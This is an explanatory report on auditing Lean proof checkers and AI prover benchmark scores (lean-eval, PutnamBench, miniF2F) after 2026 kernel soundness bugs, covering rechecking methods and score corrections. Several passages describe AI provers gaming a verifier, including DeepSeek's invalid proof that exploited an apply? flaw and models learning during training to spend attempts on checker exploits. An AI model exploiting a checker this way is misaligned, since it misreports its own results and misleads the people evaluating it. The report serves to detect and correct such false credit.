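Requiring every checker to accept a proof increases false rejections. In November 2026, lean4lean wrongly rejected 7 of the 150 valid test proofs on the Arena. An auditor who used all three checkers and automatically struck out any proof that one of them rejected would remove some legitimate results. Disagreement between checkers is a reason to examine the proof before deciding whether to deduct a point.

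### Smaller kernels, verified kernels and the Arena

After the Collatz disproof, the Lean project promised to invest in more testing, hardening and independent checkers. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, questioned the design of the kernel itself in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He objected to how much some proof assistants put in the one component that everybody has to trust. He wrote that he wasn't gloating, since Isabelle had had soundness bugs too.

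The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, is roughly 500 lines long and implements a handful of logical rules. Code outside the kernel builds recursive functions and inductive types from those rules. If that code makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. Lean's kernel instead handles inductive types directly, so a mistake in that part of the kernel can make Lean accept a false theorem.

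The 2026 bugs mostly support Paulson. When Lean's developers wrote Lean 4, they extended the kernel with nested inductive types, built-in projections and fast arithmetic on large numbers, largely for performance. The Collatz bug was in nested inductive types, #14807 and nanoda's own fault both involved projections, and the GMP problem affects the arithmetic. But a smaller kernel on the same runtime would still have been open to the memory-counter exploit. Redesigning the kernel also doesn't help with existing scores, so in practice re-auditors have to choose among the checkers that can read today's proofs.

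It may also be possible to prove that a checker is correct. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a project to do this for a Lean checker written in Lean. The work has already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed, and Carneiro plans to use it to justify future changes to the kernel. It had not caught #14576, which was also in lean4lean.

The Lean Kernel Arena is currently the best public comparison of Lean proof checkers. It runs each checker on invalid proofs, valid proofs, and corner cases where either accepting or rejecting is fine. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed on Mathlib. A checker can decline a test that uses features it doesn't support, and the Arena also counts a crash or timeout as a decline.

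The page for late November 2026 has 36 entries and uses 97 invalid proofs. Nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel in Lean 4.35.0 rejected all 97. Nine other entries accepted between one and six of them. There are fewer than 36 independent checkers, because the official kernel appears as both a stable and a nightly release, and some other entries are versions of one program for different platforms. Several entries, including checkers written in COBOL and TeX, are more experiments than serious tools.

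A perfect score shows only that a checker handles the faults people have thought to test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that this fork of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the June 2026 suite. At the time, nanoda still had its projection fault, which the fork had probably inherited. The suite has almost doubled since, and judging by their names, some of the current tests cover the nested-type bug and the stuck-expression bug. An auditor can use the Arena to rule out a checker that fails known tests, but not to certify that a checker is sound.

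### What happened to the recorded scores

These bugs most directly affect lean-eval, because it relies entirely on Comparator. Running nanoda was still optional in Lean's July 2026 instructions for Comparator, so whether lean-eval's scores were exposed depended on whether nanoda was enabled.

As of June 1, lean-eval's security document described nanoda as disabled for every problem. The Lean developers maintained the document under leanprover, their account for publishing code. The maintainers wanted to wait for a fix to the way nanoda handled text strings. They knew the risk and warned in the document that a soundness bug in Lean's kernel would become "a false-credit vector". Kumar's disproof appeared less than eight weeks later.

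The rest of the system was unusually well protected. The maintainers tested whether a submission could leave a hidden program running to swap the compiled proof for another before Comparator exported it, and the sandbox stopped the program from starting. Other automatic tests confirmed before every evaluation that the sandbox was working. These precautions don't protect against a kernel that accepts a false proof, so the strongest harness in the field was still vulnerable.

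According to Lean, the lean-eval code repository dates from April 10, 2026, so lean-eval could have been exposed to the Collatz bug for at most about three and a half months before the fix came out, plus any delay in installing it. On June 1, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 solved problems, all of which were exposed to the bug.

This doesn't mean the proofs are likely to be wrong. An exploit would have needed a metaprogram that built a malformed definition and passed it directly to the kernel, which serves no purpose in an honest solution. Auditors could start with any stored files that contain code for adding definitions this way, but running a current nanoda on all the proofs would settle whether any of them exploited the Collatz bug.

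lean-eval has since closed the gap for new submissions. Lean's instructions from mid-November 2026 state that the test program always requires approval from both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Both now come with the Lean toolchain, which avoids mismatched versions. The arrangement has a cost: lean-eval may not receive an urgent nanoda fix until it adopts a toolchain that includes it.

There is no public sign that anyone has rechecked lean-eval's older results. The November instructions cover new submissions and don't mention rerunning earlier ones. Lean is well placed to recheck them because it keeps each new submission indefinitely and records the toolchain behind each result. Solvers can't easily trigger a recheck themselves, because the service returns the original submission if they resend an identical one. Outsiders can rerun public solutions, but solvers with private code can keep it private.

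The benchmark's legacy leaderboard probably preserves results from lean-eval's old submission service. Axiom Math's prover is first on it with 264 solved problems, and that figure was the same on September 2, the day lean-eval moved to a new service, and on November 23. Lean's published material offers no evidence that the bugs led the maintainers to distrust those results and set them aside.

The unchanged total of 264 doesn't show that the proofs are sound either, because it would be the same whether somebody had rerun every proof successfully or nobody had rerun any. Lean fixed the three bugs that Selsam reported during that period, so even results the maintainers had accepted with a repaired 4.33.0 kernel were exposed to known bugs again by the time the page was twelve days old.

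PutnamBench's scores are exposed in the same way, but each laboratory runs its own harness, so there is no single setting to look up and a kernel fix doesn't automatically trigger a recheck. MerLean-Prover used Lean 4.28.0, which is within VulnCheck's range of affected versions for the Collatz bug. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used 4.9.0, which is also in that range. Its results include the 49 PutnamBench proofs that George Tsoukalas ran through SafeVerify in June 2025. That recheck relied on Lean's own kernel, so it couldn't have detected an exploit of this bug.

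Withdrawing DeepSeek's score on that basis would be unreasonable. The known exploit is elaborate, and there is no sign in those proofs that the model had found it. But the 2025 recheck showed only that the proofs passed the best tools of the time. Anyone who wants to rely on them now should check them with current versions of the kernel and nanoda, and publish both version numbers.

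## Checking old proofs after the software has changed

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote its proofs for Lean 4.9.0, but the official fixes for the kernel bugs of 2026 begin with version 4.32.1. Rechecking the proofs by compiling them on a current release rejects many valid ones, because much besides the kernel has changed in between.

### Why an old proof stops compiling

A stored proof is a list of instructions written for one particular front end and library. In May 2025, the user RexWang recompiled DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19.0, a release about ten months newer than 4.9.0. Most of the failures came from renamed theorems. If a proof cites a Mathlib lemma by a name that no longer exists, Lean stops with an "unknown constant" error. David Xu's build on the old version, which he described in the thread on Ren and colleagues' prover, had already printed many warnings about deprecated theorems,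 whose names Mathlib's maintainers intend to remove.

Tactics change too. RexWang found that `norm_cast`, which simplifies conversions between kinds of number, failed in places where it used to work. *Lean Refactor Arena*, a benchmark for improving existing Lean proofs, lists the same problem, along with changes to the set of lemmas that Lean's simplifier applies automatically. Even an improvement to a tactic can break a proof. If the tactic now finishes a goal it used to leave half done, the next line has no goal to work on and Lean reports an error.

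RexWang also ran into changes in precedence, the rules for reading an expression that lacks full brackets. These changes are more worrying than a missing lemma because they can affect a theorem's statement as well as its proof.

Resource limits also cause failures. Lean limits how deeply its procedures can call themselves, and some of DeepSeek's proofs exceeded that limit on the newer version. Version 4.33.1 made the kernel reject any natural number that takes up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit (Lean, 2026). A number that size has more than 300 million digits, so few benchmark proofs will reach the limit, but the kernel would reject one that did even if its logic were perfect. The same release rejects some unusual inductive definitions that earlier kernels accepted.

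Upgrading Lean sometimes makes an old proof easier to check. The valid proof of mathd_numbertheory_221 had run out of memory on laptops with Lean 4.9.0, but RexWang reported that it ran quickly and used little memory on 4.19.0.

Laboratories tend to stay on old versions because upgrading is laborious, so benchmark proofs are often out of date by the time they are published. In August 2025, Joseph Myers asked on the Lean chat why the AI research group Numina was using Mathlib for Lean 4.15.0 in a project. Jason Rute replied that it had been the current version in January, when the project got its funding, and that keeping Lean projects up to date is a hassle. Auguste Poiroux guessed that DeepSeek had stayed on 4.9.0 for a similar reason, since its tools and data were probably built around its own modified copy of Mathlib.

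### 73 rejections and one invalid proof

RexWang's axiom check had passed all of DeepSeek's 439 released proofs on Lean 4.9.0 except the one that exploited the `apply?` flaw. He found that 73 of the 439 failed on Lean 4.19.0, and raising the recursion limit fixed 7 of those. The table shows the score each method would have given across both halves of miniF2F.

| Method | Proofs accepted | Share of the 488 problems |
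|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own harness, Lean 4.9.0 | 439 | 90.0% |
| Axiom check, Lean 4.9.0 | 438 | 89.8% |
| Recompiling, Lean 4.19.0 | 366 | 75.0% |
| Recompiling with a higher recursion limit | 373 | 76.4% |

A naive recompile would have removed 73 problems from the solved count, even though the flaw had added only one. The effect on DeepSeek's headline score is less certain because that score covers only the test set, and RexWang didn't report how many of the 73 were in it. If the failures were spread evenly, the test score would have dropped from 217 problems (88.9%) to about 181 (74%).

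At least 72 of the 73 rejected proofs had passed the axiom check on the version they were written for. The remaining one was probably the invalid proof, because that proof had given an error when Poiroux tried it in Lean's online editor, which ran a newer release. Before the upgrade, a proof picked at random from the 439 had about a 0.2% chance of being invalid. A rejected proof had at most a 1.4% chance, so an auditor who treated every rejection as an exploit would have been wrong at least 72 times out of 73.

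The error message is much more useful than the rejection. A missing lemma name breaks valid and invalid proofs alike, so that error is no reason to suspect a proof. It would be more significant if the old kernel rejected the finished proof term, or if the theorem was missing from the old environment despite a successful build.

Naively recompiling old proofs would also distort a ranking. The older a prover's toolchain, the more names and tactics will have changed since, so the oldest entries would probably lose the most points whether or not they had exploited the flaw.

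### Four ways to recheck an old proof

An auditor can recompile the source on a new version, edit the proof to work on that version, run a backported checker on the old version, or export the old proof term and check it with a repaired kernel. A pass means something different in each case.

| Route | Software that builds the proof | Kernel that checks it | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
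| Recompile | New | New | The original text still proves the theorem, as the new library defines its terms |
| Port | New | New | An edited version of the text proves the theorem |
| Backport the checker | Old | Old | The original text proves the theorem, unless the old kernel is at fault |
| Export the proof term | Old | Repaired or independent | The original proof is valid in its original library |

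Recompiling the old proof is the easiest check, and a pass is good evidence that the proof is valid, because the new front end rebuilds it from unchanged source and the repaired kernel checks it. But a pass doesn't show that the theorem statement still means the same thing. *Lean Refactor Arena* compares only theorems whose text is byte-for-byte identical in every version, but the meaning of identical text can still change if a library definition changes. The auditor should compare the theorem with a reference statement that the benchmark's maintainers have checked on the new version.

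It makes sense to recompile everything first, then use a slower method for the proofs that fail. With DeepSeek's proofs, this would have left 73 to investigate, or 66 after raising the recursion limit.

Porting a proof means editing it until it works. Replacing an old lemma name with the new one doesn't change the argument. But when a tactic no longer finishes a goal, somebody has to supply the missing steps, and those steps may never have been in the original. An editor who filled the gap that `apply?` left in DeepSeek's invalid miniF2F proof would have produced a valid proof of a true theorem and wrongly confirmed DeepSeek's credit for solving the problem. A language model doing the porting could easily do this without anyone noticing.

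A ported proof shows that the theorem is provable. Whether it also supports the prover's score depends on the edits made during porting, so auditors should publish them. Auditors could reasonably accept changes to names, notation and resource limits automatically and have a person review everything else.

It helps to know which release broke the proof. When a user called pandaman hit a bug in October 2025, Kim Morrison explained that Lean's nightly builds form a single sequence, so he could search them by repeatedly halving the range. He found that the bug affected builds from October 3 to October 25. Lean 4.19.0 came ten monthly releases after 4.9.0, so the same method would take about four tests to find the release where a given proof first failed, and the release notes might explain why.

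### SafeVerify's versions for old proofs

Backporting a checker means adapting it to run on the Lean version that the proofs need. *SafeVerify* has a separate branch, or parallel copy of its code, for each of several published sets of proofs:

| Proofs | Lean version |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, miniF2F | 4.9.0 |
| Seed-Prover, published solutions including the 2025 IMO | 4.14.0 |
| Kimina-Prover and its preview version, miniF2F | 4.15.0 |
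| Trinity, a result related to the ABC conjecture | 4.20.0 |

SafeVerify needs these branches because it reads compiled files, and a compiled file works only with the version of Lean that produced it, so no single installation could handle all four sets. With the branches, the auditor can check the proofs unchanged, so a renamed lemma can't cause a false rejection.

This is the right method for a front-end flaw like the one in `apply?`. The old kernel had never accepted the invalid proof, so SafeVerify on Lean 4.9.0 only had to detect that the theorem was missing.

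The method fails for a kernel bug because each branch relies on the old release's own kernel. VulnCheck lists all four of these releases as affected by the Collatz bug. Old branches can also lack fixes to SafeVerify itself. It isn't clear from SafeVerify's documentation whether they received the January 2026 repair, so anyone using one should check the code.

SafeVerify can also reject a valid proof, whatever its age, because it refuses any file containing a definition marked `partial` or `unsafe`. This rule was designed mainly for programs that come with proofs of correctness.

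### Moving a kernel fix to an old release

Running a repaired kernel inside Lean 4.9.0 would give the auditor the benefits of backporting without relying on a faulty kernel, but Lean's developers don't offer this. In June 2025, Kim Morrison wrote that the developers weren't ready to backport fixes to earlier stable releases unless the bug was a show-stopper. Kevin Buzzard added that nobody promised backward compatibility and that his own project moved to the current Lean and Mathlib about once a week.

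Lean's developers evidently considered the soundness bugs of 2026 serious enough to patch between full releases, but they patched only the release series that was current at the time. They released 4.32.1 and 4.32.2 within a week of each other in July. Auditors could get the fixes for #14806, #14807 and #14838 in version 4.33.1, released on August 21, more than three weeks before they appeared in 4.34.0. But there is no official repaired version of 4.9.0, 4.14.0 or 4.15.0.

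Somebody could backport the fixes to an old kernel, since Lean's source code is public and the release notes identify the change that fixed each bug. The history of #14807 shows how this can go wrong. The bug was in a test for whether something is a proposition. After fixing the test, the developers found another copy of the old code in a different kernel file, which they corrected in #14843. Anyone who had backported only the first fix would have had a kernel that looked repaired but was still partly faulty.

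A privately patched kernel is also a checker that hardly anyone else has tested. Its result could be useful as extra evidence, but an auditor who wants others to trust the audit would do better to export the proof from the old version and check it with a kernel that other people use.

### Exporting the old proof

To export a proof, the auditor installs the old version of Lean with its original libraries, compiles the file and runs an exporter on the result. The exporter writes the theorem, its proof term and everything they depend on as plain data. A repaired kernel or an independent checker then reads the data.

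This avoids nearly all the problems that broke the 73 proofs. The tactics have already run on the version they were meant for, and the checker never reruns them. A lemma that Mathlib has since renamed is still in the file under its old name, along with its proof. According to *Export format*, a chapter of the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, producing the file is "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem". The chapter argues that nobody has to trust the exporter, because the checker displays the declarations it has checked and the user can confirm they are the right ones. For hundreds of proofs, it would be more practical to compare the declarations automatically with reference statements exported from the same old version.

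Exporting is the best method for a kernel bug because it tests the original proof with a kernel that doesn't have the bug. It can also be quick. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, an independent checker written in Rust, checks all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes with 6.3 GB of memory. DeepSeek's 439 proofs also use Mathlib, so an auditor could export them together and check the library only once.

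None of the volunteers who rechecked those proofs in 2025 tried this. They were looking for a front-end flaw, so they didn't need to. Today, the new checker might not be able to read the old file, because the export format has changed.

Lean 4's exporter originally used the format from Lean 3, with additions for new features. By December 2025 that format couldn't handle some names in current Lean libraries because they contained spaces. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, said in Xue's thread that he planned to finish a new version based on JSON and then update the checker to match. *Future work and open issues*, from the same online book, calls the switch a major version change.

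An old copy of nanoda would read an old export, but it would also have the projection fault that Bailey's project fixed in July 2026. A better solution is to convert the file or adapt the new exporter to run on the old version of Lean. Both take some programming, but neither changes the proof.

Compatibility also depends on definitions, as well as the file format. Checkers replace basic operations on natural numbers with faster built-in arithmetic, which is correct only if the definitions in the export match the ones the checker expects. According to *Future work and open issues*, the Lean community hasn't settled on a way to confirm that they match without trusting the exporter. This matters more for old libraries, since their definitions may differ from those the checker's author had in mind.

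The exporter also has to match the version of Lean that compiled the proof. This requirement caused problems for James Hanson when he tried Comparator. Reservoir, Lean's package index, now lists 51 versions of the exporter, and the recent ones have the same version numbers as Lean's releases, which makes it easier to find a match.

### How lean-eval handles versions

lean-eval avoids many of these problems by fixing the software in advance. In Lean's instructions from spring 2026, there was one approved exporter, numbered 4.30.0-rc2, and one approved copy of Comparator. By mid-November, Lean supported two versions, the stable 4.35.0 and the release candidate 4.36.0-rc2. Each has its own fixed copies of Mathlib and the other libraries. A solver's files indicate which version they need, and the evaluation service selects it. The exporter and checker always come from that same release.

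The benchmark uses one statement of each problem for both versions. Automatic tests confirm that every statement compiles on both without unexpected warnings, but they don't compare what the statements mean. If a definition in Mathlib changed between the two versions, solvers could be working on slightly different problems under the same name.

The benchmark's strict requirements for library versions are justified, because a Lean version number alone doesn't identify the software behind a result. One optional library, Stacks, uses the same stable release of Lean as lean-eval but a different revision of Mathlib, so the setup won't load it until somebody publishes a matching build. "Lean 4.35.0" doesn't specify the Mathlib revision, and "Lean 4.9.0" leaves out DeepSeek's modified copy of Mathlib.

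This policy ensures that new proofs run on known software but doesn't keep old proofs running. Version 4.30.0-rc2 is no longer one of the two supported versions, so a solution from April 2026 may not compile if someone resubmits it. To recheck it, the maintainers would have to either restore the old toolchain and export the proof, or port the proof to a supported version.

### What to keep for a later recheck

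A laboratory can make all of this much easier by saving the right files when it first publishes a score. For each accepted proof, it should keep:

- **The source.** This means the complete file exactly as the prover submitted it, including any imports or settings that the harness added. A digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets others confirm that nobody has changed it.
- **The toolchain.** The record should give the exact release of Lean, including any release-candidate number, and the versions of the exporter and every checker.
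- **The dependency versions.** Mathlib and other libraries need an exact revision, plus a copy of any private modifications.
- **The reference statement.** It should come from the benchmark's maintainers, with its own revision number, so that the auditor doesn't have to reconstruct it from the prover's file as GasStationManager did.
- **The compiled or exported proof.** An export is more useful in the long run because a compiled file needs the exact version of Lean that made it. The laboratory should also record the version of the export format.
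- **The resource limits.** These include the time, memory and recursion limits, and any settings that changed them. Without them, an auditor might take a crash for an invalid proof.

The source matters most because an auditor who has it and the exact version numbers can usually rebuild the rest. A saved export is a backup in case an old library or a prebuilt version of Lean can no longer be downloaded.

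lean-eval's own records have improved in this respect. In spring 2026, leanprover's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026) stored the exact revisions of the benchmark and of the solver's source for each solved problem. But for the source this was only a pointer to the solver's own repository, and a recheck would have been impossible if the solver had deleted it.

The service that opened in September keeps its own copy. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, it records the source's revision and digest and stores an encrypted archive before evaluation begins. It may keep the archive even if the evaluation rejects the proof or fails to finish. Keeping rejected proofs matters because faults can also make a checker or harness reject valid proofs, as happened with PutnamBench's evaluation code in 2025. A laboratory that keeps only its accepted proofs can recheck them and remove points, but it can't find valid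 proofs that were wrongly rejected.

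## Recomputing scores and correcting published claims

A recheck gives each stored proof one of three results: valid, invalid or no verdict. "No verdict" covers crashes, version failures and proofs that nobody could obtain. Turning these results into a new score requires several judgment calls, so two careful auditors could publish different scores from the same results.

### Scores as ranges

If E of a prover's S recorded solutions are exposed to the flaw and not yet rechecked, its true count can be anywhere from S − E to S. If F proofs have failed rechecking and U still have no verdict, the range narrows to between S − F − U and S − F. A proof that stopped compiling after a software upgrade belongs in U, because nobody has shown that it is invalid.

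Suppose two provers have attempted all 672 PutnamBench problems. Prover A's laboratory replaced a flawed harness partway through, after it had certified 40 of A's solutions. Prover B's laboratory replaced its harness much earlier. (The provers and their numbers are invented.)

| Prover | Recorded (S) | Exposed (E) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 40 | 270–310 |
| B | 295 | 5 | 290–295 |

The leaderboard has A ahead by 15, but the ranges overlap, so the true order is unknown. An auditor who only wants the order may not need to recheck all 45 exposed proofs. Once 26 of A's exposed proofs have passed, A has at least 296 and is ahead whatever the remaining results. Once 21 of them have failed, A has at most 289 and is behind. If neither happens, the order may depend on B's five exposed proofs.

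Sampling works badly when exploits are rare. DeepSeek's 439 released miniF2F proofs contained one exploit, and a random sample of 50 would have missed it 89% of the time. Rechecking an entire final set of proofs takes only hours of computing, so there is little reason to sample.

In the meantime, it makes more sense for the leaderboard to keep the recorded order, mark the exposed entries and name the flaw than to rank provers by the bottom of their ranges. After a kernel bug, E may equal S for every prover, and that ranking would tie them all at zero. If a laboratory hasn't supplied its proofs by an announced date, the maintainers could rank it by the bottom of its range, since only the laboratory can narrow that range.

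### New attempts and old rejections

Under pass@k, a prover gets credit for a problem if at least one of its k attempts is a valid proof. After rejecting an invalid proof, the auditor should therefore check the other attempts at that problem, if the laboratory kept them, before removing credit.

The harness may also have stopped early. If a prover was allowed 1,024 attempts at a problem and the harness accepted an invalid proof on attempt 300, it would have moved on to the next problem with 724 attempts unused. Running those 724 now, with the same model and settings, completes the original test. Running a fresh set of 1,024 would bring the total to 1,324, which is unfair to a rival that failed the problem after 1,024 attempts and was not rerun.

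For provers that call Lean as they work, k isn't well defined, and the budget is a better limit. Logical Intelligence's reruns of its Aleph prover are a useful precedent, although they had nothing to do with a checker flaw. Aleph first solved 500 of 660 problems with a limit of $100 each. The company then ran it on the 160 unsolved problems and 12 new ones with a limit of $300, and it solved 137 of those 172. The leaderboard entry noted that the two runs had different limits.

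A note like that matters because provers tend to solve more problems when given more time. In the chat thread on *PutnamBench*, Jason Rute said in 2024 that the pass rate in his team's experiments grew roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed, which made it hard to compare provers given very different amounts of time. A rerun with a larger budget or a newer model should therefore be listed as a new entry, not as a correction to the old one.

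A repair that only makes the checker stricter can't turn a rejection into an acceptance, so after most of the flaws in Lean, rejected attempts don't need to be rechecked. But a fault can cause both false acceptances and false rejections, and PutnamBench's own evaluation code once rejected correct proofs. When a fault causes both, removing only the false acceptances would make scores too low.

Counting recovered proofs, which failed originally but pass when rechecked, favors laboratories that kept their failed attempts over those that deleted them. An auditor can avoid this by basing the ranking on previously accepted proofs and listing the recovered ones separately. Some old attempts will pass only because a newer version of Lean has a stronger tactic. Those shouldn't count at all, since they failed with the tools the prover had at the time.

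### Corrected statements

An auditor who reads hundreds of proofs will probably find faulty theorem statements too. Correcting them during the same audit is efficient, but the auditor should publish the two corrections as separate steps, giving first the score with the original statements and a repaired checker, then the score with corrected statements. DeepSeek's PutnamBench count would be 49 after the first step and 47 after the second, which would show that the drop came from correcting the statements and not from the checker flaw.

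Correcting statements can also raise a score. In his to-do list for DeepSeek, Rute guessed that miniF2F contained more false problems than trivially true ones, so a prover might do better on a corrected version. Other statements are true but needlessly hard. In Rute's thread on ProverBench, Deming Xu gave the example of an equation with nested fractions. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the proof has to deal with zero denominators, which nobody would worry about on paper. Xu couldn't get DeepSeek's model to prove the equation.

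A corrected statement needs a new proof, and every prover in the comparison should get the same chance to find one. In practice, the prover being tested at the time often benefits most. By August 2026, according to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had proposed corrections to 28 PutnamBench statements while trying to prove them, and the maintainers had accepted them all. The company's cost figures exclude attempts made before each correction. That is defensible, since a prover can waste any amount of money on a false theorem, but earlier provers had no such allowance. Hilbert, a prover from researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego, set its record of 462 solved problems before at least 15 of the corrections were made. Until someone reruns Hilbert, a fair comparison should exclude the problems whose statements changed.

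### Changing totals

PutnamBench has also grown, from 640 Lean problems in July 2024 to 657 by March 2025. DeepSeek gave the total as 658, later papers used 660, and the 12 problems from the 2025 competition brought it to 672. Most of these changes are small, but they are enough to change the order of provers in a table. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*, a page that collects published results, lists a count and a percentage for each prover. The last column here gives the totals consistent with both figures.

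| Prover | Solved | Printed percentage | Total that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 462 | 70% | 660 |
| Seed-Prover | 331 | 50.4% | 657 |
| Hilbert, with gpt-oss-120b | 88 | 13.3% | 660 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13.4% | About 640 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | 7.1% | 658 or 660 |

Goedel-Prover-V2 solved two fewer problems than the weaker version of Hilbert but has the higher percentage. Sorting by percentage would put them in the wrong order even if every proof were valid.

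The remedy is to publish the count, the total and the benchmark's revision together, and to compare provers only on problems that both could have attempted. Such a comparison is sometimes possible without results for individual problems. Aleph solved 637 of 672 problems in December 2025, and at most 12 of those were new, so it solved between 625 and 637 of the older 660. Hilbert's 462 is far below that range, and the 15 statement corrections Aleph had made by then are too few to account for the difference.

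If a problem doesn't compile in a prover's version of Lean, it should stay in the total and count as unsolved. Otherwise a laboratory could raise its solve rate by choosing a version in which the hard problems don't compile.

A total score can also hide a change in which problems were tested. When Harmonic cleaned up miniF2F, it moved problems between the validation and test sets, so a score on its test set covers a different selection of problems from a score on other versions. Justin Asher responded to Rute's to-do list by combining Harmonic's statements with the original split. Rute had asked DeepSeek not to create another version without consensus.

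Auguste Poiroux, who maintains a corrected version of ProofNet, suggested that leaderboards add a "version" column. Eric Wieser wanted maintainers to choose between a fixed dataset, which may contain errors forever, and a living one that they keep correcting. A living dataset seems better for a benchmark that people still use, as long as the old revisions remain available. Without them, nobody can separate the effects of a checker repair from those of new statements.

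Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is a good comparison, although a program checks final answers there instead of Lean proofs. Epoch at one point knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. On May 11, 2026, it warned on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it promised new scores once people had checked the flags. The second version came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, and the first version is still available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Epoch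 recomputed older results only for a selection of notable models, according to its posts as reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The early warning and the preserved first version are worth copying. The rescoring is harder to copy because Epoch runs its own evaluations, while PutnamBench relies on laboratories to run theirs.

### Retraining or a new evaluation

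If the laboratory used the flawed checker to reward the model during training, the flaw may also have affected what the model learned. Whether the model then needs retraining depends on what the laboratory claims.

Rechecking a model's stored proofs with a repaired checker is enough to correct a claim about how many problems it solves. A new evaluation with the repaired checker also works, and is the only option if the proofs are gone. Either way, any proofs that exploit the flaw will now fail. Rute's to-do list didn't ask DeepSeek to retrain its current prover.

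A new evaluation can still underestimate the training method. If each honest attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a prover that makes 1,024 independent attempts solves the problem 64% of the time. If the prover has learned to use half of its attempts on an exploit that no longer works, its success rate drops to 40%. The lower figure is the correct score for the model as released, but it is a poor guide to what the same method would have achieved with a sound checker.

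Claims about the method itself therefore need a new training run, for example claims that reinforcement learning taught a model some skill or that one training recipe beats another. If the laboratory can't afford to retrain, it should withdraw the claim or say that it applies only to the flawed setup. Retraining is also advisable before anyone uses the model to generate training data for the next model, though filtering its output through a repaired checker would remove the invalid proofs and cost much less.

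### What the publishing rules require

Most papers on AI provers appear first on arXiv, which doesn't require peer review. Authors can change a paper there only by posting a new version, and the old ones stay public. On its help page *To replace an article*, arXiv tells authors to give a reason in the comments field and warns that readers will otherwise "generally assume the worst".

When a paper is withdrawn from arXiv, the server adds a new version with no paper attached and displays the authors' reason, but the full text of earlier versions remains available. The help page *Withdrawing an article* rules out withdrawing a paper to update it and says authors should post a replacement instead. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and sorted the stated reasons into ten categories, including critical errors, so authors do withdraw papers over serious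 mistakes. Neither arXiv help page requires anyone to correct a wrong score.

Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarizes the current advice to journal editors from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). A correction suits a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct, while a retraction requires clear evidence of unreliable findings or misconduct. The previous edition, COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), words the first point in a way that fits benchmarks well: retraction usually isn't appropriate if the main findings are still reliable and a correction would deal with the errors.

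COPE also lets editors publish an expression of concern when a problem is credible but they can't yet tell whether the paper needs a correction or a retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends one if the investigation will take some time, such as several months. An exposed score awaiting a recheck is in much the same position. The guidelines also allow a retraction notice to name the outsider who raised the problem, with permission. That would suit this field, where volunteers, some using pseudonyms, do much of the rechecking.

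Machine-learning conferences have a patchwork of rules:

- **NeurIPS.** Authors can revise an accepted paper before the final deadline, but NeurIPS advised them in 2024 to keep new or changed content to about 10%. A corrected score fits easily. A new headline result may not.
- **PMLR.** This series publishes the proceedings of ICML, among others. PMLR requires the volume editor's permission to correct a mistake in a published PDF.
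- **ACL Anthology.** The archive for computational linguistics has the clearest scheme. *Requesting Corrections* distinguishes an erratum, which people read alongside the original, from a revision, which they read in its place. It keeps retraction for serious errors that drastically affect the findings.
- **ACM.** Authors who want to withdraw a work need the consent of every co-author and the editor, under ACM's policy.
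- **IEEE.** A reply reproduced in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020) said that there was no mechanism for correcting a conference paper, because each conference is a stand-alone publication. Authors could correct the error in later work.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences have no robust process for correcting mistakes, and propose a dedicated "Refutations and Critiques" track. A re-audit of several provers would suit this track well, since it is substantial work that would currently most likely be posted in a chat thread.

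### Matching the correction to the error

One invalid proof among hundreds usually requires a corrected count, a dated note on the leaderboard and a new version of the preprint. The note should include the problem's name, the flaw and the checker version used in the recheck. For the preprint, a sentence in the comments field is enough, such as "One invalid proof removed; score now 309 of 672; conclusions unchanged." If a conference has already published the paper, the same sentence can go in an erratum. Withdrawing the paper would be excessive and would hide the valid results behind a notice about the invalid one.

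How serious the error is depends on what the paper claimed, not just on the number of bad proofs. A claim to have beaten the previous best score holds as long as the corrected score is still higher. DeepSeek's corrected count was 47, and the best earlier prover in its paper solved 8, so DeepSeek could have lost another 38 solutions and still held the record. If a paper claims that its prover solved all 672 problems, a single bad proof is enough to invalidate that headline claim.

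When a headline claim fails but the method and most of the results stand, the authors should revise the paper and say so in the abstract. Quietly replacing the number isn't enough, because people who remember the old claim have no reason to read the paper again. The ACL Anthology observes that revisions typically don't highlight the original's errors, so an erratum alongside the revision helps. DeepSeek's main result held up, but a finding with its own section heading turned out to be an exploit, so a revised paper that acknowledged this was the right form of correction.

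Full withdrawal or retraction is appropriate when a correction would leave little of the paper. This applies to a paper that consists of one machine-checked proof of an open conjecture if that proof relied on a kernel bug, and to a paper about a training method whose advantage disappears once the exploits are removed. A score that nobody can recheck because the laboratory lost the proofs is a harder case. COPE lists data that are no longer available among the reasons for an expression of concern. A permanent note that the score is unverified seems fairer than treating it as false.

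None of these rules covers company websites, where some of the largest claims first appear. PutnamBench requires a paper or preprint, so the authors at least have a document they can revise. Readers who saw only the announcement may come across the correction only on the leaderboard.

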